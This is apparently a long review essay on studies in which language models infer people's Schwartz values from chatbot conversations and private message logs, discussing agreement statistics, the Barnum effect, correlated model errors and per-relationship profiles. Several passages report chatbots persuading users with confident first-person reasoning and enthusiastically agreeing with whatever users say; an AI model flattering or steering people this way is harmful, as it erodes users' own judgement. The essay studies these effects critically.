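| Benevolence: dependability | 38.1% | 79.4% | .24 | .48 | .83 |
| Power: dominance | 23.8% | 55.6% | .23 | .74 | .53 |
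| Universalism: tolerance | 31.7% | 76.2% | .19 | .29 | .67 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | .15 | .74 | .70 |
| Conformity: rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | .12 | .78 | .78 |
| Power: resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 | .60 | −.12 |
| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 | .71 | .79 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 | .78 | .78 |
| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 | .18 | .05 |

Three-quarters of the model's ratings for self-direction of thought fell within a point of the person's own, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .01. Humility had the highest kappa of any value, although fewer than three-fifths of the model's ratings for it were within a point.

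The model's ratings were further from people's own answers on humility than on self-direction of thought, but they tracked the differences between participants much better. For self-direction of thought, 36.5% of ratings missed by one point, 23.8% by two and 1.6% by three or more, so the average squared miss was about 1.5 (.365 × 1 + .238 × 4 + .016 × 9). A kappa of .01 means that shuffling the same ratings among the participants would have given almost exactly the same average. For humility, the average squared miss was at least 3.1, about twice as large, but participants differed so much from one another that shuffling would have raised it to at least 6.0.

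The poor result for self-direction of thought may be due to the measure rather than the model. People's own answers to those three items had a reliability of only .18, so there was little stable to match.

High reliability doesn't show that the model's ratings are accurate either. The model's median reliability was .78, against .72 for the people, and Yun and colleagues suggest from this that chats can yield value scores as internally consistent as a survey's. They can, but a judge who forms one wrong impression and applies it to three similar items will also be consistent. The model's ratings of face, for example, had a reliability of .78 but a kappa of only .07.

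These percentages don't fit the 20 participants the study reports throughout. Twenty people answering three items per value would produce 60 pairs of ratings, but no whole number out of 60 gives 46.0%, for example, while 29 out of 63 does. Every percentage in the table fits a total of 63, which is what 21 people would produce. The study doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a pilot participant or from one person entered twice.

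Removing one person's 57 pairs can't change the overall rate much. The percentages across all 19 values work out to 360 exact matches in 1,197 pairs, or 30.1%. Without that person, the rate would be between 26.6% (if all 57 pairs were exact matches) and 31.6% (if none were).

### What the correlation of .58 can mean

Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about .58 between the model's ratings and people's own "at the value level", which they call moderate alignment. They don't say which two sets of numbers they correlated, and that greatly affects how to interpret the result.

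The .58 could be the correlation between two lists of averages, the whole group's mean self-rating on each of the 19 values and the model's mean rating on each. The phrase "aggregated value level", which appears elsewhere in the paper, fits this reading best. The .58 would then not show whether the model can tell one person from another. It would also be a poor result, since the comparable figure for the Polish judges was .95. It would mean the model was often wrong even about what this group of young people cared about on average.

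They may instead have correlated all the value scores, 19 for each person, in one pool. Most of the correlation could then come from the typical profile. If a judge gave everyone the group's average profile, like Model A in the earlier example, the correlation with the real scores would be the square root of the share of all variation that comes from differences between values. For a correlation of .58, that share only has to be about a third (.58² = .34), which seems easy to reach because people's priorities are so alike. The same problem arises if .58 is the average of the correlations between each person's own profile and the model's version of it, although the exact arithmetic differs slightly for ranks.

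The third reading, which is more favorable to the model, is that the researchers correlated self-ratings and model ratings across people for each value separately, then averaged the 19 results, as Skimina and Cieciuch did. The average of .58 would then be well above the .35 for spouses and friends. This is hard to reconcile with the kappas, which average only .25, though still possible because kappa also counts errors of level, which correlations ignore.

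Yun and colleagues don't report how well the average profile matches each participant's answers, or how much the model improves on that match. Without this simple comparison, .58 can't count as evidence that the model's estimates captured anything specific to individuals.

The kappas are better evidence. Each one concerns a single value, so knowing that people generally prefer benevolence to power doesn't raise it. General knowledge could still lift a kappa slightly above zero, because the 63 pairs behind each one seem to combine three different items. For example, most people who care about money would agree more readily that they want "the power that money can bring" than that they want expensive things to show off. Even so, kappas of .3 to .5 for humility, achievement, stimulation and several others suggest that the model inferred something about the particular person from the chats.

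### Which values came through in chat

Friends and relatives did best on hedonism, tradition and power over resources, and worst on face. The model also did badly on face and reasonably well on hedonism. But tradition and power over resources, where the Polish judges reached correlations of about .5, were among its worst values. The model did best on humility, where people's raw agreement was near the bottom. Across all 19 values, the model's kappas and the human correlations were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about .1.

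The two sets of numbers are not on the same scale, for several reasons, so the .36 difference between a spouse's .51 for tradition and the model's .15 does not show how much more accurate the spouse is.

- Kappa penalises a judge who rates everyone too high or too low, and a correlation doesn't.
- The kappas compare answers to single items, and the Polish correlations compare averages of several. With the people's median reliability of .72 for three items, one item alone has a reliability of about .46, which lowers the ceiling for even a perfect judge from about .85 to .68.
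- The kappas use raw answers from 1 to 6, whereas the Polish study centred its scores.

The order of the values within each list is safer to compare, but the sample has only twenty people. At that size, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.16 to .66, so the gap between .37 for stimulation and .26 for nature could easily be chance. The gap between .48 for humility and .07 for face is more interesting, but it needs to be replicated in another sample.

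Still, there are good reasons why tradition would be harder to judge from chat. A husband sees his wife go to church and keep the holidays, but Day had only what people chose to type, and they seldom typed about such things. The researchers had a model sort the chats into topics. Of the 2,207 topics it found, only 6.3% concerned culture, compared with 23.4% for other people and 22.0% for daily life.

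The model also failed on power over resources. Its reliability was −.12, which means that its scores on the three items tended to contradict each other. It appears to have treated wanting the power of money, wanting to be wealthy and wanting to display wealth as different things. The distinction is defensible, since many people would like to be rich but would be embarrassed to display their wealth. But the participants mostly agreed or disagreed with all three items together. A model that reads every item this literally misses what they have in common, which is what the questionnaire measures.

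Yun and colleagues attribute the good result for humility to their sample. They suggest that drive and a modest tone were both easy to recognise in a young and ambitious group. This seems plausible, because a chat contains many examples of a person's tone.

They also found that the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power, though they don't give the size of these errors. They attribute the pattern to training, which they say makes language models favour openness to change. That's possible, but the chats themselves could produce the same pattern. People who talk to a bot about their plans and opinions give evidence of self-direction in almost every session. If they never mention their grandparents' customs, and the model treats unmentioned values as unimportant, it will underestimate tradition whatever its training data contained.

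### Silence, a kebab and shame

The clearest case of this concerned national security. A doctoral student in educational technology gave a 5 to the PVQ item on how important it is to him that his country is secure and stable. The model gave him a 2 because, by its account, he didn't really think about the subject. He had sent only 70 messages, fewer than anyone else, and the subject had never come up.

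In terms of Funder's four steps, the information was not available, but the model could have made a better guess. When a judge knows nothing about a person's view on something, the most accurate estimate is what similar people usually say. Someone who never mentions his country's stability in a chat about dinner and deadlines probably values it about as much as anyone else does. The model instead treated the absence of evidence as evidence of a low score.

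Another participant had the opposite experience on the same item. He and the model both answered 5, and the model cited his fondness for a war strategy game, his reading about risks from AI and his plans for law school. He found the reasoning remarkably precise. It may have been, but a judge could also reach 5 by guessing what most people say, so one correct score can't show that the evidence contributed to it.

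A different kind of mistake involved a participant who had told Day about a cheap but good kebab he'd had for lunch. On the item about wanting to be wealthy, the model gave him a 2 and cited the kebab. His own answer was 5, and he laughed at the connection. People eat cheap kebabs whether or not they are rich or want to be, so the remark was barely relevant to the value.

In a third group of cases, the model drew the wrong conclusion from relevant remarks. A business analyst had written to Day that "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model answered 6, with a stated confidence of 95%, on the item about how important it is to her that no one should ever shame her. She answered 3 and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. The model had good evidence that she often felt ashamed. But Schwartz defines face as the goal of protecting one's public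 image, and someone can be shy and self-critical without pursuing that goal. Another participant also distinguished the shame he inflicted on himself from a fear of public humiliation.

The model made a similar error when scoring dominance. One man enjoyed provoking Day to see how it would react. The model took this as a wish for power over people and scored him 5, where he had scored himself 2. He said he was just curious. The way a person teases a chatbot may be weak evidence of how he wants to treat people.

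Sometimes the model missed a connection that seemed obvious to the person. A café cashier rated caring for nature at 6, but the model gave him a 2. He had talked to Day about meditation and was surprised that the model hadn't connected it with caring for nature. An outsider might not have made the connection either, since plenty of people meditate without thinking about nature.

The model gave a confidence level with each score. If it was usually less confident when it was wrong, users could have discounted the bad guesses. Yun and colleagues don't report whether it was, and its 95% confidence in the shame case suggests it may not have been.

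### When people compare the portraits themselves

So far, the standard for accuracy has been the person's own questionnaire answers. But people misread items, tick numbers carelessly and sometimes don't know themselves well. One could instead show them the model's description of their values and ask whether it is right.

Yun and colleagues did this in a two-hour interview session. In one part, each person saw two unlabelled charts of the 19 values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, and chose the one that seemed more like them. Fifteen of the 20 chose their own and five (25%) chose the model's. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, so people probably saw a difference.

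A perfect model would produce charts identical to people's own and would win about half the time, so the model's 25% should be compared with 50%, not 100%. The result also doesn't show that the model judged five people's values better than they could themselves, because some of them gave more ordinary reasons for preferring its chart. One woman had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she would answer more decisively if she did it again. The cashier said the model did best on the items he had found most ambiguous. In these cases, the model's chart may have been better because the questionnaire had measured the person's values less accurately than usual.

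Participants also compared each real chart with a version that reversed all its scores. Choosing the real chart is weak evidence that it was accurate. Reversing a typical person's priorities puts power near the top and kindness near the bottom, so almost any ordinary profile would look more familiar than the reversed one.

Participants viewed the technology more favourably than the agreement figures would suggest. Of the 20 participants, 18 agreed that a map of topics a model drew from their chats accurately represented their values, and by the end 13 thought that AI can understand human values. A description of someone's values can feel accurate to them without being especially accurate, and the average kappa was .25, although that figure is based on the questionnaire rather than the map.

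### The Barnum effect

One reason is the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague description that would suit almost anyone as a description of oneself in particular. Horoscopes are the usual example. In a classroom demonstration in the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and most of them considered it a good description of themselves. The effect matters for chatbots because some people already ask them for horoscopes. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026), a study of AI fortune-telling in China, draws on research on the effect.

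A description of someone's values can easily be accurate without being specific to that person. For example, "You care deeply about the people close to you, but you also need the freedom to make your own decisions" describes the two or three most popular values in the world, so most readers would correctly recognise themselves in it.

One part of the study comes close to testing the effect. A model answered five questions in the participant's place, two about society and three that the participant had written to get to know potential friends. One version of the model drew on the chats, one on the participant's 19 value scores from the questionnaire, and one on randomly generated value scores, while a fourth tried to be the participant's opposite. Participants rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing which version had produced it.

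| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Participant's value scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The random answers contained nothing about the person, yet their average rating was about 3.5, the middle of the scale. This is the Barnum effect or something close to it. Some participants said they gave middling marks because these answers were nice, or general enough to cover any values. One participant gave a 6 both to the answer based on his chats and to its supposed opposite, explaining that the two didn't contradict each other.

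But it can't account for everything. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because both versions had only 19 numbers and no personal details. Answers based on the real numbers scored about 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those based on random ones, so people could evidently recognise something of their own values in an answer.

The advantage of the chats over the questionnaire scores was much smaller, ranging from zero on wealth to less than half a point on community. Style may explain some of it, since the version based on chats copied people's way of writing and mentioned details such as a fear of heights. The rating combined content and style by design, because people in the pilot tests had judged them together.

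The random scores were also rather easy to beat, because they could describe someone who cares most about power and least about friends, and few people are like that. An answer based on the average person's values would be much harder to beat. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the remaining lead comes from knowing the participant and how much from knowing what people generally value.

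For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of ratings from 18 regular ChatGPT users, whom they asked to upload their chat histories. OpenAI models extracted facts from a selection of messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts, such as that a user who offers to finish work while ill may feel under pressure. Participants rated 215 conclusions about themselves and judged 77.2% accurate. The conclusions covered identity, interests, habits, relationships and goals as well as psychological traits and values, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on values alone.

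The rated conclusions probably aren't a fair sample either. The software produced about 411 per person, and each participant rated about twelve. Participants picked half of these because they stood out, and the software chose the other half for being the most sensitive. Nobody rated conclusions about someone else. If people had accepted, say, half of the statements drawn from a stranger's chats, 77% would look much less impressive. A statement like "May feel work pressure while sick" would suit a lot of people, though they would surely have accepted fewer concrete claims, such as what the stranger's job was.

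Participants readily rejected conclusions that were specific and wrong. One complained that the software had treated a single request as a lasting habit. The software described another as interested in acting after he brainstormed about it for a business course. In a third case, it treated details from a job advertisement that the user had pasted in as facts about the user. People ask chatbots for help with many things they don't care about, so a model that can't tell a task from an interest will misjudge its users.

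### Self-discovery or persuasion

After the blind comparison, Yun and colleagues told participants which chart was which and let them read the model's reasons for every score, and several changed their minds.

Some changes look like real improvements. Two participants realised from the model's reasoning that they had misunderstood questions. The doctoral student admitted that a wish to be rich, which he had kept out of his questionnaire, did show in his chats. A historian who had given caring for nature a 5, where the model gave it a 2, conceded that she does little to protect it. But her concession shows how the meaning of the question can shift, because the item is about whether nature is important to her, not how much she does for it. She may well have been right the first time and merely felt guilty about not acting on it.

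The national security item is more troubling. When the doctoral student read the model's claim that he didn't really think about his country's stability, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had based this claim only on the subject never coming up in the chats. They gave him no new evidence about himself, yet he began to doubt an answer he had given on his own. The researchers call this automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement.

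The way the model presented its reasons probably made this more likely. It wrote them in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, and imitated habits such as opening with "oh, hmm". For participants, reading a confident argument in their own voice was probably different from hearing it from a stranger. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, also found that the bots often used persuasive language and proposed solutions confidently. With a few users, the bots enthusiastically agreed with whatever the person said.

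Many participants in both studies enjoyed the experience and felt they had gained from it. One ChatGPT user compared the conclusions to a journal that had picked up patterns he would never have noticed in his own chat logs. Monteiro and colleagues found that users were, on average, far more interested than distressed, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. In the study with Day, the largest change in attitude was that more people considered chatbots helpful for understanding their own thoughts and feelings. That view may be justified, and even a wrong score can be useful to someone who works out why it is wrong.

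However, a verdict that people give after reading the model's reasons is almost useless as a measure of accuracy. Those reasons may have changed the person's answer, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the person or the model was right. Yun and colleagues recognize this and separate perceived alignment from actual alignment throughout. They warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them. To make a chatbot's reasons easier to resist, they propose that it ask for the user's view first, give reasons for and against its conclusion, and show how uncertain it is and which messages it relied on.

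An experiment could test whether the model helps people discover their values or persuades them to change their answers. Researchers would give some participants the model's real scores with its reasons, and others deliberately wrong scores with equally fluent reasons. If people moved towards the wrong scores just as often, the reasons would be persuading them rather than informing them. Researchers could also ask a close friend of each participant to rate the same values without seeing the chats or the model's scores. If the doctoral student had discovered that he was indifferent to his country's security, his new answer should be closer to his friend's rating than his old one was.

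## Messages to friends, family and colleagues

Everyone who chatted with Day was talking to the same bot, which they had just met. Most people have also written years of messages to friends, parents and bosses, and they may come across differently to each of them. In *Value FACES*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to draw up a separate value profile for each of a person's relationships. The profiles measure what they call demonstrated values, the values a person expresses within one relationship, which may differ from the person's general priorities.

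Eighteen people each uploaded three to seven chat logs from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, for a total of 79. Each log covered at least two months of messages with one person or group. Twelve participants were men, and half of all participants were under 20. Participants chose which logs to share, and some people in the pilot sessions admitted withholding the most sensitive ones. The sample may therefore lack some of the conversations that show values most clearly.

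### From chat logs to value profiles

The software first cuts each log into conversations, starting a new one whenever more than two hours pass between messages. In pilot tests, cut-offs of under an hour often split a single exchange in two, and cut-offs of over four hours merged unrelated exchanges. The choice of cut-off had little effect on the profiles, however. When the researchers cut three logs at eight other thresholds, from half an hour to twelve hours, the new profiles correlated about .99 with the originals.

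Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, then processes each conversation separately. Its input includes both sides of the exchange, with labels in place of names, but it rates only the participant. It scores each of Schwartz's ten values from 1 (the person rejects the value or acts against it) to 5 (the person strongly demonstrates it), or outputs "no data" if the conversation contains no evidence either way.

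The model that judged the chats with Day had no such option, so it gave a student a low score for valuing his country's security when he had never mentioned it. In Koo and colleagues' pilot tests, models without the option also gave low ratings to values nobody had discussed.

Offering a "no data" option didn't fully solve the problem. In early tests on 245 of the researchers' own conversations, 38% of Gemma's scores were 1s. For the same conversations, only 3.4% of the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a stronger model, were 1s, and it answered "no data" in more than two-thirds of the cases that Gemma scored 1. The researchers then told Gemma that absence of evidence is not evidence that someone lacks a value. Its share of 1s fell to 20%, still roughly six times GPT-5.2's rate. Koo and colleagues found many of the remaining 1s defensible. Putting off work, for example, might count as weak evidence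 against conformity.

To keep weak evidence from counting too much, the model also estimates how revealing each conversation is overall ("insight") and how clearly it shows each value ("confidence"), both from 0 to 100. These two numbers determine how much a rating counts:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × (confidence ÷ 100)

Suppose Ana's log with her mother contains four conversations, and we want her score for security.

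| Conversation | Security rating | Insight | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to turn down a job | 5 | 90 | 80 | .736 |
| Whether to lend her brother money | 3 | 50 | 50 | .300 |
| Arranging Sunday lunch | 2 | 10 | 20 | .056 |
| A film they both saw | no data | 40 | 0 | none |

The first weight is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.736. The weighted average of the three ratings is (3.68 + 0.90 + 0.11) ÷ 1.092, or 4.3. Their plain average would be 3.3, or 2.75 if the model had scored the film as a 1.

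Both estimates in the formula come from the model that produced the rating, so a conversation the model misreads with high confidence counts for more than one it reads correctly with low confidence. The researchers chose the value 0.8 because pilot participants found the resulting profiles closest to their own view of each relationship. The researchers didn't test the parts of the software separately.

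The evidence also varies widely by value. Self-direction, stimulation and conformity received a score in over 94% of the 5,869 conversations, but universalism did in 21% and tradition in 18%. That fits the poor result for tradition in the chats with Day.

### Telling one relationship from another

Koo and colleagues first tested whether the profiles differ between relationships. For each participant, they set aside a random 30% of the conversations and averaged the rest into one profile per relationship. They then matched each set-aside conversation to the relationship with the most similar profile, using only the conversation's value ratings. The matches were correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. The paper describes this as twice the odds of guessing, which here means the matches were correct about 1.6 times as often. Matching beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants,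 and the advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the split 100 times.

The ratings contain some information about whom a person is writing to, although a single conversation is a weak clue. That doesn't mean they describe anyone's values accurately. One participant was rated high on achievement in a Discord group about speedrunning, or finishing video games as fast as possible. Almost anything written there will look like achievement, and a program could identify the group from its subject alone, without any information about him.

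Even a consistent mistake by the model would help with the matching. If it always mistook teasing for a wish to dominate, high power scores would still identify the friends he teases. The model also read the other person's messages, so an ambitious boss might have raised an employee's achievement score despite the instruction to rate only the employee. Because the split was random, two conversations from the same week about the same project could end up on opposite sides of it. The matching would be harder if the profiles were built from older messages and tested on newer ones.

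The ratings also followed Schwartz's circle. Across conversations, ratings of neighbouring values tended to rise and fall together (average correlation .26), while ratings of opposite values tended to move in opposite directions (−.17). As with the Polish judges, this is only limited evidence of insight. The instructions cast the model as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it rated all ten values at once, so it could have produced the circle from the theory alone.

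### Asking people before showing them the results

The second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. Before participants saw their profiles, they rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more conformity toward my boss than toward my mother" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 18 people gave 174 answers. Excluding neutral answers, 71.2% matched the direction of the difference the software had inferred, compared with 50% expected by chance. People also agreed more strongly when the software had inferred a larger difference. Each additional standard deviation in the inferred difference multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.78.

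The order matters because, as in the study with Day, people may change their answers after reading a model's reasons. One participant found some of his results "completely opposite" to what he had answered, but after reading the conversations and the model's explanations, he said he couldn't dispute any of the logic. If the researchers had asked him only then, they would have counted his case as a success for the software. He may well have been right to reconsider, since he admitted he hadn't been thinking of all his conversations.

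However, the software chose the questions. Someone with four relationships has six pairs of relationships, and comparing each pair on ten values gives 60 comparisons. The software kept those with a statistically significant difference and asked about the ten largest differences. The 71.2% is therefore its accuracy on the claims it had most evidence for, and its accuracy on the other 50 is probably lower. Some of the ten differences may also have looked large by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 60 comparisons would be significant even if the person behaved identically with everyone.

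Koo and colleagues chose the questions this way because people may not notice small differences in how they behave, so if a participant disagreed with the software about one, nobody could tell who was wrong. That is a fair reason to leave out the smallest differences, and no question concerned a difference below .22 standard deviations. But the selection also hides differences the software missed. A participant might feel strongly that she is more cautious with her father than with her friends, but if the software found no such difference, no question would cover it. Researchers could first ask people to name the biggest contrasts, then check whether the software finds them.

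Chance accuracy of 50% is also too low a baseline. Most people would guess, without reading any messages, that a student shows more achievement to an academic advisor than to friends. *One and Not the Same* (Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo, 2012) summarises earlier evidence that such differences are typical. Achievement was especially important to people in their role as students, while conformity, tradition and benevolence were especially important in their role as family members. A judge who knew only that one recipient was an advisor and the other a friend would therefore beat 50%, much as a judge who knows only the average person's values scores well on profile agreement. Koo and colleagues don't report how well such a judge would do, so it's hard to tell how much of the 71.2% reflects what was particular to these relationships.

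The test also assumes that people know how they come across. *Do people know how others view them?*, a 1993 review of eight studies with 569 participants, casts doubt on this. It concluded that people work out how others see them mainly from how they see themselves, and that they overestimate how similar their impressions on different people are. Carlson and Furr (2009), in *Evidence of Differential Meta-Accuracy*, argue that earlier studies gave people little chance to make different impressions. In their own study, which compared parents, friends from home and friends from college, participants could detect differences in how these groups saw them. That supports using participants' own reports to compare relationships from separate parts of their lives, such as those with a boss and a mother, but gives less support for comparing relationships within one part, such as those with two people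 at work.

A better check might be to ask the people who received the messages. Koo and colleagues decided against using outside readers, who would have intruded on private messages and lacked the history needed to understand them. Ana's mother, by contrast, has already read every message Ana sent her and knows the history behind them.

### Agreement among twelve models

Before choosing Gemma, the researchers had 12 models rate the same 245 conversations from four of their own friend groups. On single ratings, two models differed by .84 points on average. Random ratings from 1 to 5 would differ by 1.6 on average, so the models agreed to some extent. Agreement looked much better for whole profiles. When each model's ratings were averaged over an entire chat log, two models' rankings of the ten values had an average rank correlation of .81.

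The .84 covers only cases in which both models gave a score, about a third of all comparisons (53,389 of 161,700). In the rest, at least one model answered "no data" or failed to return a readable answer. The figure therefore leaves out disagreement over what counts as evidence, on which the models differed considerably. GPT-5.2 found evidence for a value 67% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5-mini only 45%.

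Averaging explains much of the improvement for whole profiles, since random errors in single ratings partly cancel out. The correlation was lowest, at .69, for the log with only 24 conversations. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share or the effect of what they have all learned about people in general. Schwartz and Bardi found a worldwide ranking of values, and chats between friends probably have their own typical ranking, with pleasure and novelty near the top. Twelve models that had learned these rankings would agree with one another even if their ratings reflected little about the particular person.

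Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds for models that choose the better of two AI-written answers. They used ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and found an average correlation of .21 between the judges' errors. One can convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

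effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

For the ten judges this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × .21), or about 3.5 independent judges. More capable models were more accurate but shared more of their mistakes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an error correlation of .56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If errors about values were correlated to the same degree (.21 to .56), the 12 models would be equivalent to between about 1.7 and 3.6 independent judges. Errors about values might be less or more correlated than this, because choosing between two answers is a different task from judging values.

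Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The paper also showed that a model grading other models' answers overrates those weaker than itself, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct.

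In choosing Gemma, Koo and colleagues treated closeness to stronger commercial models as a sign of quality. Gemma's ratings had a cosine similarity of .969 with GPT-5.2's, but cosine similarity is nearly always high for lists of positive numbers. If GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a model that answered 3 to everything would have a cosine similarity of 3 ÷ √10, or about .95, with them.

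Models that agree with each other can also be accurate. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three models largely agreed about the severity of ADHD symptoms in descriptions written by AI systems. The researchers warned that shared biases could produce such agreement, so they checked the models' accuracy by having human experts rate 20 of the descriptions. The experts' average ratings closely matched the models'. Such checks are needed because even very consistent ratings can be wrong. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), personality ratings were highly repeatable but correlated at most .27 with people's ratings of themselves.

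Another reason for caution with private messages is that all 12 models read the same transcripts, so none of them had information about anything that happened outside the chat, however different their training.

### Jokes, phone calls and shared history

Participants found several errors of this kind. One participant's messages used language that sounded threatening and religious but referred to some silly photographs and an inside joke about the film *The Exorcist*. Neither person in the chat would have taken the words literally, but a reader with only the text had little reason not to.

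Other errors came from misreading the messages. The model gave one man a low universalism score for a conversation with his mother because it took a joke seriously. In another case, it interpreted a participant's effort to finish a group task as concern for the group's welfare, but he said he had "just wanted to get things done". Koo and colleagues think larger models would handle sarcasm better, which seems likely because Gemma was a small model by 2026 standards.

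Even a better model can't use conversations that are missing from the data. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. Another mostly used voice chat on Discord, which the software didn't capture. A third had proper conversations with a friend on Discord and used iMessage only to arrange when to meet, so a profile based on iMessage would have described the friendship quite differently from one based on Discord.

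Participants often dismissed a mistake about one conversation but still found the overall contrast between relationships plausible. They may be right to do so when the mistake is an occasional misread joke, because one bad rating among hundreds barely changes the average. The absence of phone calls from the log is a bigger problem. If a son calls his father whenever something serious comes up, the log contains only their less serious exchanges, and adding more messages makes the software's estimate more confident but no less one-sided.

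Some scores may also reflect how people write more than what they value. One participant noticed that his benevolence score with a close friend had risen as the two became more formal, but politeness can be a sign of distance between friends who show affection by insulting each other. Another participant linked her low self-direction score with her parents to how often she apologised, though people who apologise a lot can still insist on making their own decisions. Human readers also disagree about which values a text expresses, so their judgments don't give models a simple standard to match.

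### One person, several profiles

A third participant was surprised by how much self-direction she showed in messages to her boss. On rereading them, she realised how often her boss let her choose her own path. If she deferred to her mother about everything from her job to her haircut, a judge who read only her messages to her mother would rate her much lower on self-direction than one who read only her messages to her boss.

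Koo and colleagues regard neither profile as more authentic, even if one closely matches her questionnaire scores. In their view, each describes how she handles a particular relationship, and what a person expresses shouldn't automatically be treated as an imperfect measure of an underlying priority. In their most striking case, a student took part in two group projects. He expressed power more and benevolence less in the project he led, and the reverse in the one where he was an ordinary member. Both groups consisted of people like him, and he attributed the difference to his role.

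The opposing view follows from Schwartz's definition of values as goals that hold across situations. His chapter for the European Social Survey (2023) gives honesty and obedience as examples of values that can matter at work, in sport or in politics, and with family, friends or strangers. On this view, a judge should try to identify the woman's general priorities and treat her messages as evidence that needs interpreting. When she defers to her mother, she may still value independence a great deal but value her mother's peace of mind more.

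Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo tested how far people's priorities carry over from one part of life to another. About 2,000 adolescents in Israel and Germany rated four values three times, as a family member, as a student and as a citizen. Scores for the same value in different roles correlated on average .42 in Israel and .52 in Germany. Someone who valued politeness at home more than their peers did usually also did so at school, though there were many exceptions. Imprecise measurement explains part of this inconsistency. The scales had an average reliability of .65, and correcting for it raises the average correlations to about .65 in Israel and .80 in Germany.

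This supports Schwartz's view that people have general priorities, but not the stronger idea that one set of scores fits every part of life. In a second study, of adolescents from immigrant families in Germany, those who valued self-direction more than their peers did as students tended to value it less than their peers did as members of their ethnic group. The same was true of conformity. Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues found in *Value differentiation in adolescence* that people also differ in how much their values shift, so a single profile probably describes some people much better than others.

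Momentary behaviour appears to vary even more. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States in Real-Time Behaviors* studied 13,873 everyday actions by 374 people. The values behind those actions ranked in a substantially different order from people's general priorities, and the researchers concluded that the situation mattered more. A chat message is also an action in a particular situation, so one shouldn't expect a few weeks of messages to reproduce someone's general ranking.

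Some evidence also suggests that profiles are not all equally authentic. Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Trait Self and True Self*, asked 193 students to describe their personality in five roles and rate how authentic they felt in each. They felt most like themselves as friends and least as students or employees. This might be a reason to trust messages to friends over messages to a boss, but in every role, students who felt more authentic were also more satisfied with the role (correlations from .53 to .83), so the authenticity ratings may partly reflect enjoyment. The study also measured traits rather than values, and a person can sincerely hold a value in a job she dislikes.

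General priorities seem to me the better target for judging what someone cares about *most*, because the question is about the person and not about one relationship. Demonstrated values are better for narrower purposes, such as helping someone write to her boss in her usual way. A chatbot has difficulty judging general priorities because it normally sees only the user's relationship with it. Someone who uses it only for work may show it much the same values as she shows her colleagues.

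Koo and colleagues collected data that could show how much this matters. Every participant completed the PVQ before seeing any results, but the paper doesn't compare those scores numerically with the chat profiles in its main results or appendices. The study therefore provides no figure to compare with the agreement between Polish friends and spouses, or with the results from the chats with Day.

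The interviews contain only participants' impressions. One man thought the profile from his longest relationship came closest to his PVQ profile, because that relationship had covered so much of his life. Another said he valued achievement far more than his messages showed. A third suggested that the values that stayed the same across her relationships described her, while those that changed described how she treats different people. If she is right, the average of a person's profiles across all their relationships should match the PVQ better than the profile from any one relationship. The 18 sets of scores would allow a first, rough test of this.

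## Which words and statements reveal values

To build each profile described so far, a language model judged what many individual remarks, such as a joke, a complaint or a weekend plan, indicated about a person's values. According to the lens model, it should rely most on the cues with the highest validity, meaning remarks that people with a given value make more often than other people do.

The sentence "I never went to church" shows why validity is hard to establish. Under the guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), annotators label it as expressing tradition, even though it contradicts that value, and record separately whether it supports or rejects the value. Ordinary readers may see something else in it, such as independence. The writer's own values are also uncertain, because someone who never went to church may have rejected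 religion or may just have had parents who didn't go.

A model can do three separate tasks with a text: name the value it expresses, predict which values readers will see in it, and infer what its author values. A model can be good at one and poor at another, and most accuracy figures for written text are for the first two.

### Naming the value

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models identify the values in short Russian texts. Each model read 1,000 texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and ranked the three values that fitted best. One model often gave unusable answers. For the other 20, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4, got 85.9% right on its first choice.

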